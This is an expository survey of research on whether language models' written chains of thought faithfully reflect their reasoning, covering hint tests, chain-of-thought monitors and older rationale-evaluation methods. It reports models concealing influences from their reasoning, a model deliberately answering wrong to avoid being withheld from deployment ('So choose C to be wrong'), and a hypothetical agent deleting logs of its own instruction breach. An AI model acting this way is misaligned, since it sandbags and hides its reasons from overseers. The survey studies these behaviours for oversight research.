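# Faithfulness of Written Model Reasoning: Definitions and Metrics

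## Written reasoning and the question of its faithfulness

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Given a hard question, most current models write out some working, called a chain of thought, in which they restate the problem, try an approach, and check a figure before giving an answer. The chain of thought looks like an account of how the model reached its answer, and people often read it as one.

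Faithfulness is how accurate such an account is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the intuitive definition that a faithful explanation is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Researchers still use it. One of the prompts in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the definition and warns the model not to write anything that is not its true reasoning or leave out anything that causally mattered to the answer. Yet *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, starts from the premise that no consensus definition exists. The problem is that Jacovi and Goldberg's definition assumes that a network has a reasoning process and that someone can compare a text with it. They themselves asked what each of these would mean.

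The definition matters most to people who must decide whether to trust a model or let it act. Jacovi and Goldberg described a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They thought that an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes how the model reached its prediction may be the worst case of all. AI developers now also read chains of thought as a safety check. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag suspicious cases for blocking or review. This sometimes works very well, because misbehaving models have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Such a monitor can catch only what the model writes down, though Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain need not be complete to be worth monitoring.

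Many papers already assume that a model's chain of thought is a true account of its computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and used a language model, GPT-4o, to grade excerpts from each. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety claim depended on this assumption. The share was higher among medical papers (14 of 35), though that sample is small.

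### How a model produces a chain of thought

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, the model passes the user's prompt and everything it has written so far through a stack of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel across all positions in the text, and its results go to the next layer. The top layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

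This cycle produces both the chain of thought and the answer. The essay *what is reasoning*, from the personal blog of a programmer outside OpenAI, illustrates this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Their reasoning and answer form a single stream of text, with special markers between them, and a separate program sorts the two parts afterwards.

*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, has a compact notation for the two stages. Write *p* for the prompt, *c* for the chain and *a* for the answer. The model first draws a chain given the prompt, and then an answer given both:

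*c* ~ P( · | *p* ), then *a* ~ P( · | *p*, *c* )

The prompt appears in both expressions. The model can still read the question when it answers, so the question can affect the answer directly as well as through the chain.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit of written reasoning by the extra sequential steps it allows. A model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but no more sequential steps. To get more, the model has to write a token and read it back in, so a chain of 500 tokens gives it 500 passes in a row. The paper's test task resembles following a long series of shuffles and naming the final arrangement. Small models that wrote down the running result after each step solved every length tested, while models without a chain did well only until the series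 became too long for their number of layers.

Korbak and colleagues call the chain of thought a form of working memory. Later positions in the text can read unwritten intermediate results from earlier ones, but these results can move only from lower layers to higher ones. Only a written token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. So on a task with enough sequential steps, the text must contain some of the information the model relies on.

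The theorems of He and colleagues hold whether or not the chain makes sense to anyone, so they don't imply that a person can read the model's reasoning in it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts an experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain. But dots carry no intermediate results, so under the theorems they can't lift a model above what a fixed number of passes could achieve. The theorems also don't imply that every chain is necessary. Many questions, including a lot of multiple-choice ones, are easy enough for a model to answer in one pass, and the chain may be optional for those.

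Chains of thought began in 2022 as a prompting trick. Users found that models did better on logic and arithmetic after seeing worked examples, or simply after an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write such chains because their developers train them to do so by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Korbak and colleagues think the difference between prompted and trained chains matters for how far readers can trust them. A prompted chain is ordinary output, and training pushes all ordinary output towards looking helpful and harmless. In a reasoning model, training mostly rewards the final answer and shapes the chain only through its contribution to that answer. This removes one pressure on the chain to look good without adding any pressure for it to be accurate. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic,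 told Quanta Magazine that the chances of reinforcement learning encouraging faithful chains were "not very high".

### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

A model writes its chain of thought before the answer and reads it while answering, so it can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats the two as separate forms of explanation, alongside an older form, highlights, which mark the input words that mattered most. For free text written afterwards, Jacovi and Goldberg gave the example of an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to justify each of a model's decisions. Such text will tend to sound right because the component learned to sound like a human explanation, but nothing ties the text to the decision.

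In a well-known case recounted by Barez and colleagues, researchers traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. They found features that worked like a lookup table, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, alongside features that calculated the addition. When asked how it got the result, the model described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues list this among the failures of chain of thought. It is weaker evidence of such a failure than it looks, because the model gave its description in reply to a separate question after finishing the sum, so the description had no part in producing the answer. The case does show that a model can misdescribe its own method, but separate evidence is needed to show whether a chain written on the way to an answer has the same defect.

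Reasoning written before the answer is not guaranteed to be faithful either, because a model's first pass over the question may already determine the answer, and the model may then write a chain that leads to it.

### What the reader actually sees

Users of many commercial models do not see the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* explains that users get at most a summary, that a different model writes it, and that no setting returns the raw chain. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and offers an optional summary, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes similar summaries for its Gemini 3 models. But DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents a separate field in which users receive the chain itself, and *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists Qwen and Mistral as doing the same. Text published as a chain of thought may also be a summary. An OpenAI model solved the unit distance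 problem, a famous question in mathematics, in May 2026. The company then released what it called the chain of thought, but according to Quanta Magazine, this was technically a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

There are up to three texts: the raw reasoning, a summary of it, and the final answer with any explanation it contains. They can differ a lot. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose raw reasoning anyone can read. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the raw reasoning and about 28.6% of the answer texts. Young takes this as a sign that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. That interpretation may be too strong, since a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword search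 can't tell a passing mention from an admission of influence. Still, the gap is large enough that a finding about one text shouldn't be assumed to hold for another. And if a summary omits something, an outside reader can't know whether the reasoning model or the summarizer dropped it.

### The professor example

Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question with options A to D, writes a chain of thought, and answers B. Someone then adds one line to the prompt, "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and changes nothing else. The model now answers C. Its new chain of thought argues for C with facts and inferences and never mentions the professor.

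The example is an illustration, but the added line is close to wording that Anthropic used in tests of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. In one published case from those tests, Claude changed its answer from D to C after the researchers put that answer in fake metadata, and its reasoning did not mention relying on the metadata.

In the study of cause and effect, an intervention is a deliberate change to one thing, with everything else held fixed, to find out what depends on it. Adding the professor's line is an intervention on the prompt. He et al. intervened on the chain instead. They let a model write its chain, replaced the chain with something else, and had the model answer from the original question plus the replacement. The effect depended on the kind of replacement. On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52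 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the individual tokens did as much harm, but shuffling the order of the sentences did none.

Reading a chain of reasoning is not enough to tell whether it is faithful. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) illustrates this with a simple chain in which each step should lead to the next. If all the steps agree, the model may have derived each from the one before, or it may have produced a consistent-looking explanation without those causal links. The text is identical in both cases. To tell them apart, one can change a middle step and see whether the later steps change with it.

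A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether the model would have answered C without the line mentioning the professor. No one could ever check such a claim about a person, but an experimenter can check it for a model by restoring the same starting point, removing the line and running the model again. In the example, the model then answers B. Because models usually choose tokens partly by chance, a single change of answer could be luck, so experimenters repeat the run many times or set the randomness to zero, as Young did.

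### Four questions in one

The question of whether the argument for C is faithful could mean at least four things, and the example gives enough information to answer only some of them. Most people's first reaction is that the argument obviously isn't faithful.

One way to test whether the answer depended on the written argument is to keep the professor's line in the prompt and replace the argument for C with an equally good argument for B. If the model still answers C, its own argument probably had no effect, and the professor's opinion influenced the answer directly from the prompt. If the answer changes to B, the written argument did influence it, and the professor's opinion may have acted through that argument by biasing what the model wrote. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes these as two routes, one passing through the chain of thought and one bypassing it, and treats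 the bypass as the mark of unfaithful reasoning. By that standard, the argument for C might rate as fairly faithful even though it never mentions the professor.

Written reasoning may not match what happened inside the model. Suppose the argument for C rests on a fact about chemistry. The network may have retrieved that fact, and the fact may have pushed the answer towards C once the professor had drawn attention to that option. Or the answer may already have been C, and the fact had no effect on it. Editing the text can't show which happened, so someone has to examine the computation in the layers, as the researchers did for 36 + 59.

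One test of faithfulness is whether the text predicts the model's other answers. In the example, a reader who took the argument for C at face value would expect the model to pick C without the professor too, but it picks B. The same reader might still correctly predict how the model answers other questions, such as one that depends on the same chemistry. *Position* describes a more direct version of this test, which changes a factor in the prompt that was described as decisive in the chain and checks whether the answer changes as the chain implied.

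The text leaves out the professor's line, which changed the answer. Studies with planted hints look for this kind of omission. It's harder to define a complete chain, because the answer also depended on the model's training, the wording of the question and perhaps the order of the options, and no one expects a model to list all of that. Barez and colleagues ask only for the causally important factors, but someone still has to decide which factors those are.

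Published definitions combine these questions in different ways. *RFEval* counts a model as faithful on a question if its reasoning and answer keep to a consistent position, and if inserting contrary reasoning changes the position it takes afterward. The argument for C could pass, since the model argues for C and answers C, and a contrary argument might well change its position. Barez and colleagues also require completeness, so by their definition, failing to mention the professor is enough for the chain to fail. The two definitions could therefore give opposite verdicts even when applied to the same facts about the model.

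## Faithfulness, plausibility, correctness and monitorability

A reader can judge the argument for C in the professor example without asking how the model reached C. The argument may be convincing (plausibility), it may be right (correctness), and it may help an overseer notice that something has swayed the model (monitorability). Each of these properties can hold without faithfulness, but people often take evidence for one of them as evidence that a chain of thought is faithful.

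### Plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many language-processing papers confused it with faithfulness, and that most never stated which of the two they were measuring. They thought this was dangerous for people like the judge in their reoffending example. The judge's trust in an explanation has legal consequences, and the judge can't tell from the text if the explanation is unfaithful. Most users know little about how such models work, and Jacovi and Goldberg cited evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily.

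An explanation can help people make better decisions without containing any truth about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that shows this. The system explains each output with a heat map, which scores the words of the input by how much they supposedly mattered. The map highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps of content words more convincing, so they tend to accept the good outputs and doubt the bad ones, and they do better at their task. But every map is false, since the system picked the highlighted items at random.

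The example is artificial, because a system that could tell when the model was wrong might as well report that directly. Milder versions are quite likely, though, since any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users. Chains of thought could easily show such a correlation. If a model writes muddled chains about questions that are too hard for it, a user who learns to distrust muddled chains will make better decisions without learning what determined any particular answer.

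Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argued in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that training favours plausible explanations. Developers first train a model on trillions of tokens of human writing, so its explanations resemble what a person would write. They then train it on human ratings, which reward plausibility because raters favour responses that seem coherent to them. The paper predates reasoning models, and its examples come from GPT-3.5. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer, so the argument about ratings now applies more to answers, and to any explanations in them, than to raw chains of thought. The argument about human writing still applies to both.

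### Human judgement in tests of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed several rules for testing faithfulness. Researchers should state which property they are measuring. They should not ask people to rate the quality of an explanation, because people can't tell whether it is faithful. If they understood the model that well, they wouldn't need an explanation. Researchers should also avoid scoring explanations against gold labels, reference answers supplied by people. Gold labels reflect what people think a model should do, but an explanation of a wrong prediction should describe what went wrong. The heat-map example shows why researchers should not use user performance as a test either. Claims that a model is interpretable by design need the same testing as any other explanation.

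The rule against human judgement is fairly easy to follow with heat maps, because a program can delete the highlighted words and check whether the prediction changes. Prose has to be interpreted first. Suppose the chain in the professor example had included the remark that experts tend to favour C. It would be unclear whether that counts as admitting the professor's influence, and a person or another model would have to decide. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, met this problem when they used a model to label 32 chains by whether they acknowledged a hint from an authority. They excluded two chains from the analysis because these showed possible deference without clearly attributing anything to the authority.

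Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined a related problem in systems where a selector picks some words from the input and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received no other input. But the selector might already have computed a decision and encoded it in its selection, for instance by picking words near the beginning for one class and near the end for another. A reader would assume that the meaning of the words mattered, when the predictor was using their position. Jacovi and Goldberg called this a Trojan explanation.

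To see whether this could happen, they trained a separate classifier to guess each system's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On news articles sorted into four topics, the classifier was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 25% for random guessing. They acknowledged that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the systems' design prevented it.

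They concluded that faithfulness is not enough on its own, because what an explanation claims depends on how people read it. Their proposed standard, aligned faithfulness, also requires the explanation to work in the way its readers assume. They still did not want to require plausibility, because in their view someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and persuading that person that the decision was right serves only the explainer.

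So the rule against human judgement seems to need narrowing. People, or models standing in for them, can decide what a text claims, but researchers have to use evidence about the model to decide whether the claim is true. Some tests already work like this. A person reads the explanation and predicts the model's output, and the researcher scores the prediction against the actual output. Plausibility can still affect the score, because some readers see an admission more readily than others, and good writing may make readers more generous.

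### Correctness

Reasoning is correct if its steps are true and support the conclusion. A faithful explanation can describe incorrect reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues imagined a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which a doctor would find reassuring, but the model actually relies on irrelevant details such as the day of the week of the appointment. An explanation that cited the day of the week would be faithful, and it would show the doctor that the model's reasoning makes no medical sense.

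An account can even be faithful when there was no reasoning to describe. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score chains partly on whether they contain all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They make an exception for multiple-choice questions, giving full marks to a chain in which the model writes that it guessed at random, because the chain accurately reflects the lack of reasoning. They advise checking that such statements are rare, since a model could use them to cover up bad reasoning.

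An unfaithful account can also be a valid proof. If a student asks for the value of 5!, a model may write 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The derivation is valid, but it is unfaithful if the model had simply memorized the answer. Agarwal and colleagues think the derivation is still the better reply, and this seems right, since the student is trying to learn about factorials. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a real example when it explained 36 + 59 with the schoolbook method, which works but isn't the method it had used. The professor example could be another. If the professor was right, the argument for C might be sound, even though the model would have answered B without the professor's line.

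Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't check the conclusion. A valid proof is valid however its author found it, so a mathematician can often ignore faithfulness. A doctor or a judge can't check a prediction about the future in this way, so they depend on the explanation to learn what the prediction was based on.

### Monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is doing harm. The monitor is usually another language model. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model writes a faithful chain of thought in French and the monitor can't read French, the model is unmonitorable for that monitor, even though the chain may contain all the information needed.

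Their score multiplies two rates:

monitorability score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Unlike plain accuracy, this score does not shift when one model misbehaves more often than another, so it is more reliable for comparing models. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-5 Thinking did much better as a monitor when it read only the chain than when it saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor.

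Several groups have argued that overseers should aim for monitorability instead of faithfulness. Guan and colleagues consider faithfulness unnecessary for most practical purposes. A chain of thought omits part of the model's computation, but so do other partial views that overseers already use, such as records of the model's actions. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can interpret a model's internals well enough to measure faithfulness directly. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI systems, examines whether chains contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Its experiments suggest that they might. METR prefers to think of the chain as a scratchpad that the model uses for planning and memory. On that view, consistent faithfulness is a very demanding standard that most safety analyses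 may not need.

Korbak and colleagues accept tests of faithfulness as a rough substitute for tests of monitorability, but they object that these tests mostly use simple question answering and don't distinguish models that have to write out their reasoning from models that merely tend to. They want researchers to measure directly how often monitors catch misbehaving agents. They add that a monitor's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy. A monitor with many false alarms may still be worth having if rerunning the model to get a different output takes little compute.

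Emmons and colleagues offer a measurement that takes less work. A language model grades each chain from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and for coverage (whether the chain contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). They graded only correct answers to difficult questions, where the model probably needed its chain. All five models they tested averaged above 95% of the maximum on both scales. They present the grades as separate from faithfulness, and a textbook proof would presumably score well on both scales even if the model had found the answer another way.

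OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI also expects monitoring through the chain to get harder as models become more intelligent. The study used two imperfect proxies, which were how well models reason without a chain and how well they can control what they write in one. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's report on its Astra model, which scored lower than earlier models on the company's monitorability tests. OpenAI describes this as a decrease in how much incriminating information the chain contains. That description covers only the model's side of monitorability, and a better monitor might make up for some of the loss.

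One objection to aiming for monitorability is that a monitor may predict an action but miss the reason for it. Suppose an agent deletes some log files. Its chain of thought mentions a shortage of disk space, but the agent actually deleted the logs because they recorded an earlier breach of its instructions. A monitor that only has to predict whether the agent will delete files would be correct, but an overseer deciding whether to give the agent more access would want to know about the breach.

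Defenders of monitorability can reply that the overseer chooses which property to monitor, and can choose the model's reason for its behaviour. Guan and colleagues do this in some of their tests. They change something in the prompt, check whether the model's behaviour changes, and have a monitor look for evidence that the change influenced the model. In one test, the model gets a cybersecurity question and a warning that its developers won't deploy it if they discover it has advanced cybersecurity knowledge. One chain of thought included the words "So choose C to be wrong", from which a monitor can tell that the model gave a wrong answer deliberately.

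This reply works in experiments, where the researchers planted the reason and know what it was, but in ordinary use nobody has that information. It also brings monitorability much closer to faithfulness, because checking whether a chain reveals a planted influence is essentially a hint test, except that Guan and colleagues also count false alarms. The two aims still differ in scope, since a monitor needs to detect only the property it was set up to detect. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures them separately for this reason. It measures faithfulness by whether the chain helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and monitorability by whether a monitor can recover one specific property from the chain.

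### Evidence for one property and claims about another

Li and colleagues separate four properties that discussions of oversight tend to conflate. They argue that evidence of faithfulness does not by itself establish monitorability, or vice versa. In the table, "activations" are the numbers a network computes internally.

| Property | Question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any reasoning? | Some reasoning text is available |
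| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the internal computation? | The activations encode what the text states, and this contributes to the output |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism? | Changing one small part of the network changes the behaviour predictably |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a monitor detect the property of interest? | The monitor beats a simple baseline on new cases |

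A paper that presents a coherent chain of thought has shown only that the model's written reasoning is visible, which is not enough to call the model interpretable. The survey by Barez and colleagues suggests that many papers make that claim on this basis.

Li and colleagues' first study had DeepSeek-14B, a small open-weight reasoning model, look for security vulnerabilities in 200 pieces of code. To check whether the model's internal activity supported what it wrote, they fed its text back to it and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its activations. The probes were good at detecting whether the text contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. But classifiers that saw only the words did about as well, so the probes may have shown only that the activations encoded the text the model was given.

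The researchers then had the model work on 59 of the tasks while they suppressed the pattern of activations that one probe had found. The model's verdict changed in 15 of them, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is weak evidence that the written step reflects something the model used, because the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and only 36 of the 59 pairs of outputs were clear enough to compare. For 170 of the 200 outputs, the probes also used the explanation after the reasoning block rather than the reasoning itself. Li and colleagues do not present any of this as a full validation of faithfulness.

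The researchers next tested a jury of three OpenAI models as a monitor. Each juror received the code, the chain, the final answer and a reference answer, and the researchers combined the votes to grade the analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 new cases the jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case the model wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow. The jury accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

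The jury does seem to have had the information it needed. A human expert with the same inputs agreed moderately with the original human grades (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's agreement with either person was only about 0.15. But the test made the jury look worse than a typical sample would, because the researchers deliberately over-represented cases where monitors made errors. When the researchers only distinguished correct analyses from all others, the jury scored 66% against the same 53%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

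The jury was also grading correctness. A chain can accurately record a mistaken analysis, and a jury that overlooks the mistake shows that it is bad at security, which isn't evidence about whether the chain is faithful. This study doesn't test the separate task of detecting that a model intends to sabotage code.

The second study closely resembles the professor example. Li and colleagues took 398 multiple-choice questions and added a line in which a Stanford professor endorsed a wrong option. In 48 cases, DeepSeek-14B answered correctly without the line and switched to the professor's option with it. On a history question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, for example, it switched its answer from pilgrimages to the reconstruction of trade routes.

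A monitor, GPT-5.4, then correctly classified all 22 selected cases as swayed or unswayed. But it had been given the correct answers, and every swayed case ended in the professor's option while every other case ended in the correct one. A rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22, so there is no evidence that the chain helped.

It remained unclear whether these chains were faithful. About 73% of the chains with a clear label mentioned the professor, but a mention doesn't show that the chain describes how the professor's opinion affected the answer. To find where in the network the influence acted, the researchers copied activations from the run without the professor into the run with the professor, and measured how much of the preference for the correct answer returned. They tried seven versions of this test. One scan found a promising location, but follow-up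 tests did not confirm it. Li and colleagues add that these results don't rule out a compact mechanism or show that the chains were unfaithful.

The two studies suggest that monitors can fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In the security study, monitoring failed because the jury wasn't good enough, and in the professor study it succeeded because the final answer already revealed what the monitor was looking for. Neither study provides a clear case of a faithful chain that defeats a monitor, or of an unfaithful chain that a monitor can use.

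Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish a short statement with any claim about oversight. It would list the property claimed, the text or activations examined, and each link in the argument from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict, marked supported, unsupported or assumed. They apply this to a university that uses DeepSeek-14B as a tutor. Their results would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like those tested, but not showing students the chain as an account of how the model reached its answer. The university could treat the answer as based on the chain only conditionally, because nobody had edited the chains to see whether the answers changed.

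Li and colleagues agree that stronger monitors might soon solve the problem in the security study, but a monitor that succeeds by using the answer and the reference still provides no evidence about the chain. Better monitors are also harder to test. Once a monitor may be more reliable than the people who grade it, agreement with them no longer shows that it is right, and researchers would need another check, such as running a reported exploit to see whether it works.

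## How rationales were tested before large language models

Most tests of chains of thought adapt methods that researchers developed on much smaller models, largely between 2016 and 2021. Those models were usually classifiers, which assign a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. A rationale was the reason offered for the label, either a selection of words from the input, often shown as a heat map, or a sentence or two of free text. Researchers had no record of the model's true reasons to compare the rationale with, so every test relied on an assumption about what properties a faithful rationale would have.

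### Three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three such assumptions in the literature, without necessarily endorsing them.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree. An explanation is also unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own. Researchers can check this directly when the explanation can make decisions itself, as a decision tree can. For other explanations, a person can read the input and the explanation and guess what the model decided. The assumption is doubtful, because a model that multiplies and a model that has memorized the answers could agree on every multiplication problem they are given.

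The prediction assumption is that a single model makes the same decision on two nearly identical inputs if and only if it reasons about them in much the same way. So if a small change to the input doesn't change the decision, it shouldn't change the explanation either. This is easier to test on images, where a researcher can shift every pixel slightly, than on text, where words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The assumption can also fail. For example, a model might answer C to one version of a question because of a fact about chemistry, and C to a nearly identical version because a professor recommended that answer.

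The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. A heat map can be faithful only if this assumption holds, and testing the map by deleting words relies on it too. The assumption often fails for language. In "not bad", for example, the effect of each word depends on the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg noted that researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was unfaithful, since one counterexample is enough. They expected every method to fail eventually, because an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so loses information. They wanted researchers to instead measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

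### Erasure and the ERASER benchmark

The simplest test of a highlighted rationale is erasure. A researcher deletes the words that supposedly mattered most and checks whether the prediction changes, or deletes the words that supposedly mattered least and checks that it doesn't. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark from seven datasets with human-marked rationales and included two scores based on this idea. Let *x* be the full text, *r* the rationale, and *m*( · ) the probability that the model gives to the label it originally chose for *x*:

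comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 with the rationale removed and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the model relied heavily on the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the rationale is nearly enough by itself. The names are awkward, because a good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score but a low sufficiency score.

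Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect different faults. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "a waste of time", a rationale that highlights only "dull" may be sufficient, but deleting that word will barely change the prediction because the other phrase is still there. Highlighting the whole review would score perfectly on sufficiency and probably high on comprehensiveness without explaining anything, so the length of the rationale has to be controlled. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. They also reported the same measures for randomly assigned scores.

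On a task about reports of clinical trials, one model's attention weights (the weights it used to combine the words of the text) matched the human-marked evidence far better than random scores did, at 0.506 against 0.014 on a measure of agreement. But deleting the words with the most attention had no more effect than deleting random ones, and comprehensiveness, which measures that effect, was about zero in both cases. This model was poor at the task, so its case may be extreme. On film reviews, where the model was very accurate, comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores.

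A method called LIME did best on comprehensiveness for most of the datasets. It runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results. This may have given it an advantage, since the comprehensiveness test also alters the input.

### The unnatural-input objection

A text with words missing is unlike the model's training data. When the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the cause could be the loss of evidence or the model's erratic behavior on broken text. The problem is worse for sufficiency, where the model may receive three disconnected words instead of a review.

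Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tested image recognition by masking the pixels of photographs in the order of importance given by Grad-CAM, an established explanation method, and then in random order. Accuracy fell faster with the random order. Taken literally, this result means that random scores explain the model better than Grad-CAM does. A likelier interpretation is that scattered masking damages the entire image while Grad-CAM's masks remove one region, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

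One response is a procedure called Remove and Retrain. Researchers delete the supposedly important parts from all the training and test examples, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much worse it does than a model trained with random parts missing. Because the new model was trained on examples with gaps, the gaps in the test examples are not unfamiliar input. But Wang and Wang point out that this requires a new model for every amount of deletion. If the new model does badly, the deleted parts contained useful information, but the original model may not have used it. If the new model does well, it may have learned to use clues that the original ignored.

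Researchers can also replace the words with something familiar to the model. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, combined this with retraining. Their model, T5, was first trained to fill in gaps marked with special tokens, so they marked their deletions with the same tokens. Sun describes a later refinement that perturbs the numbers representing each word instead of removing it. These methods make the input less strange, but researchers still have to argue that the substitute carries no evidence of its own.

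### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seemed to avoid these problems. In the classifiers of the time, an attention layer assigned each position in the text a weight, all summing to one, and the model based its prediction on the weighted average. Making a heat map of the weights required no deletions, and many papers presented these maps as explanations.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. To test the first expectation, they compared attention with two standard measures of a word's importance. One used gradients to calculate how sensitive the output is to each word, and the other measured how much the output changes when one word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the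 gradient measure averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. These results came from recurrent networks, which read a text in sequence and mix information from other words into each position, so the weight at a word's position is not a weight on that word alone. In a simpler model that didn't mix words, the correlation was about 0.65.

For the second expectation, they changed a trained model's attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. They also searched, for each text separately, for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the altered ones emphasized "was", but the model classified the review as negative with the same confidence. In some cases, such as detecting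 diabetes from hospital records, where a few words are decisive, changing the weights did change the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from tampering. A model computes its attention weights with a component that it trained together with everything else, so weights inserted by hand don't belong to any model that exists. Searching separately for each text also allows enormous freedom, because a review might have 179 weights and the prediction is a single number. And even if a second explanation exists, the first may still be a good one. They proposed four tests of their own:

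- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets, this barely reduced performance (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so attention wasn't doing much there and the datasets could not settle the dispute.
- They trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less remarkable.
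- They gave the trained weights to a simpler model that looked at each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the borrowed weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The borrowed weights evidently contained real information about which words matter.
- They trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's had. When the simpler model borrowed these weights, it did much worse on three of the four tasks.

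Jacovi and Goldberg analysed the dispute by looking at the assumptions each side relied on. Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, since they offered different explanations for the same decision on the same text. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, so they insisted on training a whole second model.

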